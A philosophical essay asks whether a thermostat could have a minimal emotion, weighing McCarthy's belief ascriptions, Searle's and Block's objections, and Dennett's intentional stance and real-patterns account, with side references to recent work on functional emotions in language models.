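# Could a thermostat have a minimal emotion? Graded, stance-relative and architecture-relative accounts

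## Why a thermostat might count as having an emotion

Philosophers of mind have argued about thermostats for about half a century, because a thermostat is close to the simplest machine anyone has seriously described in mental terms. It senses a room's temperature, compares it with a chosen setting, and switches the heating on or off to keep the room near that setting. Some theories describe emotion in much the same way, as something that registers how things stand relative to a creature's goals and pushes the creature to act. On the loosest of these theories, a thermostat in a cold room has an emotion.

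When a theory of emotion turns out to include thermostats, most people who notice conclude that the theory is too broad, and they narrow it. One can also accept the result, but one would then have to explain what "emotion" still means when it applies to a thermostat, and whether such a state explains anything or matters morally.

### The device

The standard thermostat discussed here has a sensor, a dial and a switch. The sensor responds to air temperature; in older models it is a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. The dial fixes the setting, in this case 20°C. The switch is an electrical contact. The bend of the strip and the position of the dial together determine whether the contact closes, so the thermostat needs no separate part to compare the temperature with the setting. Below 19°C the contact closes and the heat comes on, and above 21°C it opens and the heat goes off. Between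 those temperatures it stays as it was.

On a cold evening the room starts at 18°C with the heat on. The heat stays on until the room passes 21°C and the switch opens. The room then cools until it drops below 19°C, when the switch closes again. So whether the heat is on at 20°C depends on which of these two temperatures the room crossed last, and the thermostat keeps no other record of its past.

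Engineers call the gap between the two switching points hysteresis. The University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, a physics teaching page, explains that designers include it because small random fluctuations near the setting would otherwise keep switching the heater on and off. In the small cooker that the page models, the temperature swings well beyond this gap because the heating element keeps giving off heat after the power stops.

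A proportional controller works differently. Its output grows with the error signal, which is the difference between the target value and the sensed value:

W = P × (Ts − To)

Here W is the heater's power, Ts the set temperature, To the measured temperature, and P a constant called the gain. If P is 500 watts per degree and the setting is 20°C, a room at 18°C gets 1,000 watts and a room at 19°C gets 500. Such a controller never quite brings the room to the set temperature, because the heater produces heat only while the room is below it. If the room loses 500 watts at 19°C, the temperature settles there, one degree short. A higher gain makes the response faster, but too high a gain makes it unstable.

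A standard thermostat doesn't adjust its response to the size of the error. It turns the heat fully on whether the room is at 18°C or 5°C. Any argument that likens the strength of an emotion to the size of an error therefore applies to proportional controllers but not to standard thermostats, which are what most people have at home.

### Defining a mental state by what it does

The theories on which a thermostat might count as having an emotion are functional. They define a mental state by what causes it, what it does and how it interacts with other states, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) offers a deliberately simple example, defining pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes,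 wincing or moaning. If a particular kind of nerve activity filled that role in a human and a silicon state filled it in a Martian, both would be in pain.

Philosophers have a technique for writing such definitions without using any mental words, which David Lewis developed from the work of Frank Ramsey. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, an essay first published in 1978, illustrates it with a toy theory: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. Replace "pain" and "worry" with variables and the definition of pain becomes:

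x is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes both "ouch" and F₂, F₂ causes brow wrinkling, and x is in F₁.

Block points out that someone could easily build a machine that fits a functional definition of pain. It would need artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two internal states with the right connections, but it would feel no pain.

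The same recipe gives a definition of emotion. Something has an emotion if and only if a mismatch between its situation and its goal puts it in a state that causes action that reduces the mismatch. In the standard thermostat, that state is the closed contact. When the room is below 19°C, the contact closes and runs the heating, which warms the room.

This definition requires much less than the encyclopedia's definition of pain, which mentions a belief, a desire and anxiety. The thermostat has none of these further states, so it does not meet the definition of pain. It meets the definition of emotion because that definition requires only a single internal state linked to an input and an output. Functionalists had insisted on links between mental states to improve on behaviourism, the view that a mental state is simply a disposition to behave in certain ways. A definition of emotion without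 those links is close to behaviourism again. It also covers only emotions about something going wrong, because contentment and pride involve no mismatch to correct.

Block's essay is the standard source of doubt that a better definition could exclude the thermostat without excluding too much else. Block uses "liberalism" for ascribing mental properties to things that lack them, and "chauvinism" for denying them to things that have them. Functionalists accused behaviourists of liberalism. They accused those who identify pain with a brain state of chauvinism, since that identity rules out pain in any creature without a brain like ours. Block made both accusations against the functionalists themselves.

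A functionalist will answer that toy theories prove little, and Block agrees. He describes a drinks machine with two internal states, which one could label a desire for a dime and a desire for a nickel, and says that no functionalist would credit it with desires because the theory concerns far more complex systems. His objection is about the inputs and outputs that every functional description has to specify. If the description specifies movements of arms and legs, it excludes snake-shaped creatures that have minds. If it specifies nerve impulses, it excludes anything without neurons. If it says only that there are some inputs and some outputs, then a rich enough person could manipulate Bolivia's economy to match the functional pattern of a human mind, and Block takes it as given that an economy has no mental states. He doubts that any description can avoid both excluding things that have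 minds and including things that don't. He calls this a burden-of-proof argument and does not claim that it is conclusive.

Much the same dilemma applies to emotion. A definition that requires a racing heart and a frightened face is chauvinist, while one that requires only evaluation and correction includes the thermostat. Scientists tend to choose a definition between these extremes. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, a review of research on animals such as insects, defines emotions as transient central states that arise when an individual appraises something as relevant to its goals, needs or well-being, and that bring coordinated changes in experience, thought, behaviour and physiology. The thermostat makes an appraisal in a loose sense, but it has no set of responses to coordinate.

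### The triviality objection

The argument against the loose definition is short:

1. An emotion is a state that evaluates a situation against a goal and drives corrective action.
2. A thermostat has such a state.
3. A thermostat has no emotion.
4. So the definition in premise 1 fails.

The reasoning is valid as long as premise 1 gives a sufficient condition, so that anything with such a state has an emotion. John Searle (1980) gave the best-known version of the argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, though his was about belief. He was responding to the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had written in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even thermostats can have beliefs. Searle treats his version of premise 3 as data. He holds that the study of mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that a theory that denies them is false.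 He says openly that he is asserting this without argument.

Searle has a second objection, independent of the first. If thermostats, telephones and adding machines all have beliefs, then the theory does not explain what distinguishes minds from livers, which is what people wanted to know. Accepting that thermostats have emotions answers the charge that the definition is false, but not this charge that it is empty. The charge of emptiness is easy to overstate, though, because some things do not satisfy premise 1, such as a stone, or a heater on a timer that runs at six o'clock however warm the room is.

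One could also reject premise 2. Searle thinks that talk of a thermostat perceiving the temperature is metaphor, and that people extend their own purposes to their tools. On this view, the goal of 20°C belongs to the householder, and the thermostat evaluates nothing. The objection has some force, because the argument is ambiguous if "goal" and "evaluates" have their full sense in premise 1 but only an engineer's sense in premise 2, as they may. But a defender of the loose definition who rejects premise 2 for this reason has to say what a goal in the full sense is, which already makes the definition stricter.

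So the usual response is to revise premise 1, and two recent discussions of language models do this in different ways. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to the AI company Anthropic's use of "functional emotions" for states of its model Claude. It argues that a system with emotions must interpret situations in context and reorganise its processing in response, not just detect an emotional situation and shape its output to suit. The paper does not require bodily arousal or conscious feeling, but a thermostat still fails because it compares temperatures in the same way whether the room is cold or warm. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) sets a stricter condition, though for emotional character rather than emotion as such: the system should have stakes of its own, such as a battery level or sensor damage that its control system monitors and acts on. A standard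 thermostat does not meet this condition, because it regulates the room and nothing happens to it if the room stays cold.

These conditions are sensible and may well describe what matters in animals, but it is unclear when to stop adding them. A heating controller that responds to a frost warning by dropping its schedule, checking its sensors more often and cutting off everything inessential does, in a modest way, reorganise its processing. A further condition could exclude the controller, but it might also exclude a simple animal. The person writing the definition knows when to stop because they have accepted premise 3 and so decided beforehand what to leave out. This is a respectable method if premise 3 is as secure as Searle thinks, but if the premise is only a habit of speech, the tightened definition is based on that habit too.

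### Four things the attribution could mean

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what it denies. "The thermostat is unhappy with the cold" runs together at least four claims.

Someone who attributes a mental state to a thermostat may mean one of four things. The first is that it has a belief or a desire, such as taking the room to be too cold or having the goal of a warmer one. The second is that it has affect, or more exactly valence, the positive or negative character of a state. The cold would then be bad from the thermostat's point of view and not only from the householder's. The third is that it has a specific emotion, such as fear or relief. The fourth is that it has phenomenal experience, meaning there is something it is like for the thermostat to be in that state.

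Beliefs, unpleasant sensations and experiences can all occur without emotion. A person can believe that a room is too cold and turn up the heating for a guest without minding the cold. An itch is unpleasant, but few would call it an emotion. Looking at a patch of grey is an experience, but it need not be emotional. If *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* is right that emotion does not require conscious feeling, a system could also have an emotion without experiencing it.

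A system can represent valence without having it. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) treats functional valence in language models as a separate question from functional emotion. It examines a study by Sofroniew and colleagues, which found that the main dimension of a model's internal emotion representations correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how positive or negative those emotions are. The paper then asks whether that dimension also functions as valence inside the model, which the correlation can't establish. A thermostat, by contrast, has a crude version of that function, a push away from the cold, but represents nothing about emotions.

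The well-known arguments about thermostats mostly concern belief and experience. McCarthy ascribed three beliefs and one goal to the device, and set love and hate aside as peculiar to human-like motivation. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. David Chalmers, in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, thought it just possible that there is something it is like to be a thermostat. Catherine Wilson (2018), in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, rejects this idea. She reports that, according to Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind*, a thermostat may have experience although it does not think, learn or want. McCarthy ascribes a goal to the thermostat that this account denies it, so neither view can simply be used to support the other.

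A device might register "too cold", have the goal of a warmer room, and have some faint experience as it does so, yet still be wholly indifferent. These features together would therefore not be enough for an emotion. A separate argument would have to show that the device's states have valence at least, and probably that they involve some of the coordinated change that the invertebrate review describes.

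People who accept that a thermostat has an emotion can understand the claim in one of four ways. It may be literally true, with "emotion" meaning what it means for a person, but convey very little about the thermostat. Emotion may come in degrees, so that the thermostat's state counts as one only to a very small extent, which is different from being a full emotion of low intensity. The emotion may depend on a stance, as a pattern that an observer can find only by describing the device in a certain way, even if the success of that description is an objective matter. Or it may depend on architecture, so that "emotion" applies only to systems with certain working parts and its exact sense varies with those parts. The thermostat could then have at most the kind of emotion that a sensor, a setting and a switch make possible.

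## McCarthy on ascribing beliefs to thermostats

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had a practical reason for asking when machines have beliefs. He expected programs to deal with people and other programs, which would require rules for ascribing knowledge. A program that plans a trip, for example, has to work out what the travel agent knows. McCarthy wrote his rules mainly for belief, but applying them to emotion gives a fairly definite answer about the thermostat.

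### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* distinguishes whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. An ascription can be legitimate but almost useless. McCarthy thinks mental words are easiest to apply to machines we understand completely, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose workings we mostly don't know.

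Read strictly, McCarthy's test of legitimacy is hard to pass. If a person believes that the room is too cold, we can expect them to complain or fetch a jumper, but we can't expect either from a thermostat. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a later popular article by McCarthy, is less strict. Its example is the remark that a dog wants to go out. The remark is useful partly because it corresponds "in an informative way" to similar remarks about people. It isn't shorthand for anything in particular that the dog did, or for a fact about its nervous system. Correspondence is a weaker requirement than sameness, so a thermostat has a better chance of meeting it.

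McCarthy uses mental words for machines because our knowledge of them is limited, and his reasons don't depend on what the machines experience. Even with a complete listing of a program, we usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and simulating it may be a billion times too slow.

McCarthy's policy is to ascribe mental qualities one at a time. He is liberal about which machines can have some mental quality, but tries to be conservative about the criteria for each. He refuses to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". In an earlier draft of *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) explains that if we put most of the human mind into our definition of a mind, no existing machine would qualify, and we would lose the help that ordinary psychology gives us in understanding machines. Under this policy, a thermostat can have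 beliefs without having emotions, so ascribing beliefs to it doesn't show that it has emotions.

### Three beliefs and a goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to a standard thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK. On his account, when the thermostat believes the room is too cold or too hot, it sends the furnace a message to that effect.

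The thermostat has no other beliefs, whether about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. It also doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold". McCarthy says that the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's. We use sentences to label its states, much as we describe what a dog believes without assuming that the dog stores any sentences.

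McCarthy adds that the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on. At 20°C the heat may be on or off, and the belief that the room is OK is the same in both cases. The three beliefs therefore correspond to the bend of the metal strip relative to the dial, not to the position of the contact.

McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He chose the example because its simplicity shows what such an ascription involves, and "partly as a provocation" to people who regard such talk as intellectual sloppiness. He later compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. If every set had a single member, we wouldn't bother with numbers, but a good theory of numbers still has to include the number one.

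Ascribing beliefs to thermostats becomes more useful when something goes wrong. McCarthy's house had thermostats upstairs and downstairs that controlled the flow of hot water, and a third that controlled when the furnace heated it. At one point it was too hot upstairs because a controller had tried to turn off the water and couldn't, as a valve had stuck. The cause could instead have been a false belief. The upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace's thermostat that the water was too cold. Mental words distinguish these faults, which need different repairs. They also describe what the system lacked. It didn't know that its attempt had failed, so it couldn't adapt.

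McCarthy also considers a thermostat after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. It can no longer act on its beliefs, but he would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, since saying so might help someone fix it. He offers the "excuse" that we are entitled to think of it as a broken temperature control system and not just as a collection of parts.

### How to judge an ascription

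McCarthy thought that philosophers had trouble defining mental words because they used too few kinds of definition, and he proposed two more.

One kind of definition is relative to an approximate theory, a simplified account that covers only some features of a situation. McCarthy's example is a skier who falls. One instructor says the skier wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and another blames where he put his weight. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that it was the knees. They can settle the question without imagining a whole alternative world because they share a theory of skiing in which one can change the knees and leave everything else alone.

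Belief can work in the same way. "If the thermostat had believed that the room was too hot, it would have turned off the heat" is true in a theory that treats the thermostat's belief and goal as separate. Many physical changes could have given it that belief, such as warmer air or a bent strip. McCarthy accepts that a useful concept can seem to vanish when one examines its physical details too closely.

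His other tool is second-order definition. For a particular machine, one can write a table listing what it believes in each of its states. McCarthy thinks that no one can write a general rule that produces the right table for every machine, so he gives criteria for judging the tables instead. A good set of beliefs is economical and as consistent as possible, includes obvious consequences of its members, and changes in reasonable ways, for example through observation. It also makes the machine's behaviour rational, meaning that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.

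The thermostat's three beliefs do fairly well, since they come from observation and lead to action that serves the goal. McCarthy says the beliefs are consistent because they are independent, though a better reason is that the thermostat never has two of them at once. There is no reasoning to assess. He concedes that ascribing beliefs to the thermostat has only a modest benefit, but points out that the same beliefs fit many possible thermostats, however they measure temperature.

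The criterion of economy rules out ascribing beliefs to everything. If one table contains every belief in another plus some extra ones, the shorter table is better as long as it accounts for all the same outputs and changes of state. An empty table is enough for a stone that never changes or does anything, so the stone has no beliefs. A real stone does warm up in the sun, but it does nothing as a result that a belief would help to explain.

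Whether we can easily ascribe beliefs or goals to a machine depends on how it is organised, not how complex it is. McCarthy notes that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. A thermostat has a state that tracks the room's temperature, and it acts on that state in a way that serves a goal.

These criteria don't guarantee a single answer. McCarthy compares the problem to breaking a cipher. One can rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. A thermostat's behaviour is like a very short message, so several descriptions might fit it equally well, and one of them might be emotional.

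### "The thermostat is anxious about the cold"

Someone could add anxiety to McCarthy's table, so that below 19°C the thermostat believes the room is too cold and is also anxious about it. The anxiety would occur exactly when the belief does and lead to the same message to the furnace. The table explains just as much without it, so by the economy criterion we should leave it out.

A cleverer proposal replaces the thermostat's beliefs with emotions, so that it is anxious about the cold, anxious about the heat, or content. This table also has three entries, but it is less economical than it looks, because someone who is anxious about the cold normally believes that it is cold or may soon be. The new table therefore brings back the old beliefs and adds anxiety to them. McCarthy also holds that a machine has a belief only if every reasonably good table includes that belief. If we treat anxiety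 the same way, one reasonably good table without it is enough to rule it out.

McCarthy's other tool gives a similar result. We can hold fixed the thermostat's belief that the room is too cold and its goal of a comfortable room, and ask what would change if it were less anxious. A less anxious person might, for example, check the window less often or sleep better, but nothing would change for the thermostat when the room is below 19°C, because the heat would be on anyway.

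The best candidate for anxiety is a state that the thermostat's three beliefs leave out. When a cold room warms to 20°C, the thermostat believes the room is OK, but the contact is still closed and the heat is still on. This state is distinct from the belief and the goal, since the heat could have been off with both unchanged. It also affects how the thermostat responds to the next change in temperature, which is about as close as the thermostat gets to a mood. "It is still trying to warm the room" describes all of this, and McCarthy already allows that controllers try to do things. Calling the state anxiety, or a worry that outlasts its cause, suggests that the thermostat is also looking out for signs of cold or expecting things to get worse, and it does neither.

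Calling a thermostat anxious also has no practical use. When the upstairs rooms overheated, ascribing false beliefs to a thermostat suggested places to look for a fault, but calling it anxious would have suggested no new ones. The 1983 article quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that if the control sits on a radiator it will "think" the entire room is hot and leave the bed too cold. If the instructions had said the control would worry about the heat, the user would still have moved it to the same place.

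This result depends on how little the standard thermostat does, so it wouldn't apply to every heating controller. After a heater fails, another controller might switch from checking its sensors every hour to checking them every minute for a month, even though its setting and its beliefs about the house are the same as before. Calling it "anxious" would then describe something that the list of beliefs leaves out. But "anxious" might not be the right word, since McCarthy gives no criteria for anxiety and "on alert" might fit just as well.

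### McCarthy on emotions in machines

McCarthy never ascribed an emotion to a thermostat. In 1979 he thought we could probably program computers to exhibit love and hate, because our ordinary notions of these emotions "translate readily" into programs and data structures. He thought humour and a sense of beauty would be much harder. But he saw no need for love or hate in an intelligent machine. In his view, the problems we face largely determine the structure of human intellect, so a Martian would need a similar intellect. Human motivation, however, has many accidental features that a Martian might lack.

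*The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, a popular article, says more bluntly that present machines have "almost no emotional qualities" and that giving them any would be a bad idea, partly because people might feel sorry for them. McCarthy doesn't explain what the "almost" allows for. He calls it silly to say "This terminal hates me!" and hit the machine. His standard for liking is also fairly high, since liking someone means wanting their welfare, which requires a concept of their welfare. A thermostat has no such concept, so by this standard it can't like anyone.

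McCarthy gave a fuller account of emotion in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), which discusses what a robot would need to know about its own mind. He thought that giving robots emotions somewhat like ours would take a special effort, whereas Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher had argued that sufficiently intelligent robots would have them automatically. He held that people reason mainly with the ideas they are conscious of, and that emotions affect thought by changing which ideas those are. Anger, for example, brings to mind its target and ways of attacking it. An engineer could build something similar by giving a robot a numerical variable such as "level of fear" and letting it influence which sentences enter the robot's short-term memory. McCarthy advised against this because he wanted robots to weigh dangers against their other goals and not panic.

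In such a robot, fear would have a role separate from belief because it would affect which stored sentences come to mind. Two robots with the same sentences in memory could therefore reach different conclusions if one had a higher level of fear. The thermostat has only one belief at a time, and each belief always leads to the same message, so fear would have nothing to select from.

McCarthy's view didn't change much after that. In *Todd Moody's Zombies* (1997), he maintains that robots will need much of what makes up human consciousness but not a human emotional structure. In *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004), he is a little more welcoming and suggests that it would be useful to give robots something we could properly call hopes. He wonders whether a robot's fear could be the opposite of a hope, and says this isn't true of humans because the hormones differ. He treats hopes and fears as definite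 mental objects because they can last for years and people can observe them in themselves. A thermostat's setting can also last for years, but the thermostat cannot observe it.

In McCarthy's short story *The Robot and the Baby* (2004), a household robot pretends to love a neglected baby to keep it alive. A professor of humanities suggests that the robot may really love the baby. The computer scientists reply that it has no specific attachment to this baby, since it would treat another baby the same way if that baby gave rise to the same calculations. A thermostat also fails this more specific test, because if someone moved it to another house, it would regulate the new room exactly as it regulated the old one.

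### Searle's objection

John Searle and McCarthy could have agreed that thermostats are not anxious, but they disagreed about whether this matters for belief. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered without hesitation that it had three and listed them, and Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage.

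Searle objects that a theory must be false if it implies that thermostats have beliefs. He adds that a thermostat's beliefs, if real, would need content and conditions under which they were satisfied. They could also be strong or weak, rational or superstitious, and "nervous, anxious, or secure". On this view, something must be capable of anxious beliefs to have beliefs at all. McCarthy rejects this sort of requirement, because he ascribes qualities one at a time. If Searle is right, a thermostat's lack of anxiety also counts against its having beliefs. But Searle doesn't argue that these features must occur together, and it isn't obvious that a creature that never had nervous or superstitious beliefs would have no beliefs.

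McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) replies that Searle has misunderstood the proposal, which does not imply that every telephone and light switch has beliefs. McCarthy would ascribe beliefs to a system only where they are the best way to express what someone knows about it, and only if they meet criteria like those of the 1979 paper. He says thermostats are "sometimes such systems". For example, one might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child already understands what it is to fool someone and can use that knowledge to predict what will happen.

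This answers the charge that beliefs would be everywhere, since the economy criterion excludes stones and probably light switches. It doesn't answer another of Searle's complaints, that the difference between what has a mind and what doesn't must lie in the systems themselves and not in the observer. McCarthy's criteria restrict what an observer can reasonably say, but his reply still makes belief depend on which description is best for someone with a certain amount of knowledge. A description in terms of belief may be best for the child with the candle, but it usually isn't for a heating engineer, as McCarthy admitted when he said that we can understand thermostats well without it. He doesn't say whether the thermostat then has beliefs for the child and none for the engineer.

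## Dennett's intentional stance and real patterns

McCarthy's reply to Searle left open whether a thermostat can have beliefs relative to a child but none relative to an engineer. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, rejects this possibility. He argues that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, but that people can detect it only by using a particular method of prediction. Stance-relative accounts of a thermostat's emotion adapt this idea, so it matters how well the idea works for the thermostat's beliefs.

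### Three stances

Dennett describes three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Such predictions are reliable only while the clock works as designed. To predict what it will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance.

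When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to desire. We predict that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. As a rule, we assume it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone might wrongly believe there is a snake on a barstool because he correctly believes he seems to see one.

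For the standard thermostat in a room at 18°C, all three stances give the same prediction. A physicist could calculate how far the metal strip has bent and whether the contact has closed. An engineer could apply the rule that the heat comes on below 19°C. Someone using the intentional stance would reason that the thermostat wants the room near 20°C, believes the room is too cold because its sensor is in cold air, and so will turn on the heat.

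Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. A working thermostat's behaviour is reliably predictable, but it is harder to call it voluminously predictable, because nearly every prediction concerns the position of one switch. Dennett doesn't say how voluminously predictable a system must be to count as a believer.

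### The clam, the lightning and the lectern

The intentional stance works on people almost all the time, and Dennett thinks it also works on most other mammals, on birds and fish, and even on clams. From this stance, a clam that believes there is danger keeps its shell closed until it is convinced the danger has passed, and a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room has reached the desired temperature. Dennett also includes lightning, because an electrician protecting Dennett's water pump told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths.

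Dennett admits that this is a mixed collection and that some of the attributions may be outright frauds. But he declines to separate the things that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to treat as if they did, because he thinks the job would either never end or end in an arbitrary decision. He also points out that the intentional strategy works a little even in the worst cases.

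Dennett himself raises an obvious problem with this generosity. Suppose the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If behaving as predicted is enough to make the lectern a believer, then everything is a believer.

Dennett replies that the intentional stance doesn't help us predict the lectern any better than we already could. We knew it would do nothing, and we chose its belief and desire to fit. The stance is more useful for lightning, because the electrician's description suggests providing a better and more obvious path to the ground. But the description is useful for little else, and Dennett doesn't judge this case separately.

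A householder who knows nothing about thermostats can use the intentional stance to predict what one will do. If she turns the dial to 25°C in a room at 21°C, she can reason that the thermostat wants a warmer room and will turn on the heat. An engineer can already predict this from the design. Dennett concedes that for people of limited mechanical aptitude the intentional interpretation of a thermostat is a "handy and largely innocuous crutch", which engineers can do without. If the test is whether a description adds to what the predictor already knew, the thermostat passes only for the householder, so the result depends on who is predicting, which is the relativity Dennett wanted to avoid.

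### The Martian objection

The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed the same point about people. Suppose Martians arrive who are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do from the movements of particles. They can calculate days in advance which ink marks will appear on a stock ticker's tape. We would be to them what thermostats are to engineers. It seems to follow that, from the Martians' point of view, we have no beliefs.

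Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something. They could predict the exact finger movements and vocal vibrations with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians, seeing only the particles, wouldn't see what those alternatives have in common.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner take a telephone call in which she learns that her husband will be home within the hour, with his boss and a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only by calculating an enormous number of interactions, including how the car avoids a collision by slowing down at a crossroads five miles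 away. The human's success with so little information would look like magic to the Martian.

Dennett concludes that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. On this view, something doesn't have a mind just because someone says it does. In his astrology example, we could call people astrological systems if horoscopes predicted their behaviour, but as far as we know there are no such people, however many people believe in horoscopes.

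Some of Dennett's earlier statements sounded less realist. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes Dennett as saying that the success of the stance is a pragmatic matter, which we can settle without asking whether the object really has beliefs. Stich reads him as an instrumentalist, for whom beliefs are idealised fictions that help us predict actions. In *True Believers*, Dennett admits that he has sometimes invited the reading that belief depends on the observer, and says he wants to discourage it.

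Dennett's reply to Nozick is persuasive about people but less so about thermostats. The Martians miss a pattern because they work at the level of particles. The engineer uses the rule "on below 19°C, off above 21°C", which already leaves out everything about the metal strip that makes no difference to the heating. If the thermostat's behaviour contains a further pattern that only the intentional stance reveals, Dennett still has to say what it is.

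### Enriching the thermostat

Dennett calls the thermostat about the most degenerate case of an intentional system that could hold our attention for more than a moment. "Going along with the gag", he is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, including beliefs about whether the boiler is on, which McCarthy had denied it. But he thinks even this is too generous, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so he replaces the specific content of its beliefs with letters. It can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K.

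These letters don't stand for anything in particular. If we connected the same mechanism to a float and a valve, it would regulate the water in a tank, and "too F" would mean "too full". With other connections, it could regulate the speed of a train. The mechanism itself wouldn't have to change, so its states are about this room's temperature only because someone has connected it to the room's air and boiler.

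Dennett then improves the device step by step. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. He adds enough knowledge of geography for it to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gives it more tasks, such as choosing the boiler fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. The device can now derive each belief-like state from several others and use it in further reasoning.

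With each addition, it becomes harder to move the device to another job. A float in a water tank could replace a temperature sensor, but nothing simple in a tank could stand in for shivering people, fuel prices and Winnipeg. If we moved the device, it would register the difference and change its internal state. Eventually we can't think of any other setting in which it would work, and Dennett says it then has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He adds that this settles in practice, though never in principle, what its states mean.

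Dennett says that belief doesn't begin at any one point in this process, and that there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really has an internal representation of the world. The thermostat has a minimally demanding representation, fancier thermostats and household robots have more demanding ones, and "finally you reach us". The differences are of degree, but he thinks they are so great that we learn very little about how a person works from understanding a simple system. One reason is that the difficulty of building such systems grows explosively, and ten per cent more inputs can make the necessary machinery many times more complex.

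In Dennett's argument, the additions to the thermostat change how specific the content of its states is, but his definition of a believer depends on how well the intentional stance predicts a system. Both vary by degree, and they often rise together, but they don't have to. The standard thermostat is more predictable than any person, yet its states have almost no definite content. When Dennett says that the differences are of degree, he is talking mainly about content, and a system whose states have little definite content isn't obviously a believer to a low degree.

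### Patterns and compression

Ten years later, Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explained more exactly what the Martians would miss. Dennett starts with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. We can always send such a picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular black and white bars, we can describe the bars instead, which takes fewer bits. If some dots are out of place, we can describe the bars and list the exceptions, which still saves bits unless there are too many exceptions.

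Dennett therefore defines a pattern as real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". But the description must belong to a general system. We could agree to call one of the pictures "F" and send a single letter, but a system with a name for every possible picture would need names 900 bits long.

We can try this on the standard thermostat. Suppose we record once a minute for a day whether the heat is on, which takes 1,440 bits. If the recipient already has the temperature for each minute, we can instead send "On below 19, off above 21, otherwise no change." This rule has 47 characters and takes 376 bits at eight bits each, plus one bit for whether the heat was on at the start. If someone interfered with the heater for three minutes, we can list those minutes as exceptions at 11 bits each. The total is then 410 bits,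 less than a third of the original. A month of readings would be thirty times as long, but the rule would stay the same.

So the thermostat's behaviour contains a real pattern, but the description that revealed it doesn't mention beliefs or desires. We could try "It wants the room between 19 and 21", which is a little shorter, but we couldn't work out from it whether the heat is on at 20°C. To recover the readings, we would have to add that the thermostat leaves the heat as it is while it is satisfied. The description would then be at least as long as the switching rule, and we would also need to know how a rational agent with these desires would behave.

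If we recorded the lectern's position every minute, we could compress the whole record to "It stayed put." That is a real pattern, but compression shows only that there is some order in what a thing does. To show that the order is a matter of belief and desire, we would have to compare the intentional description with rival descriptions.

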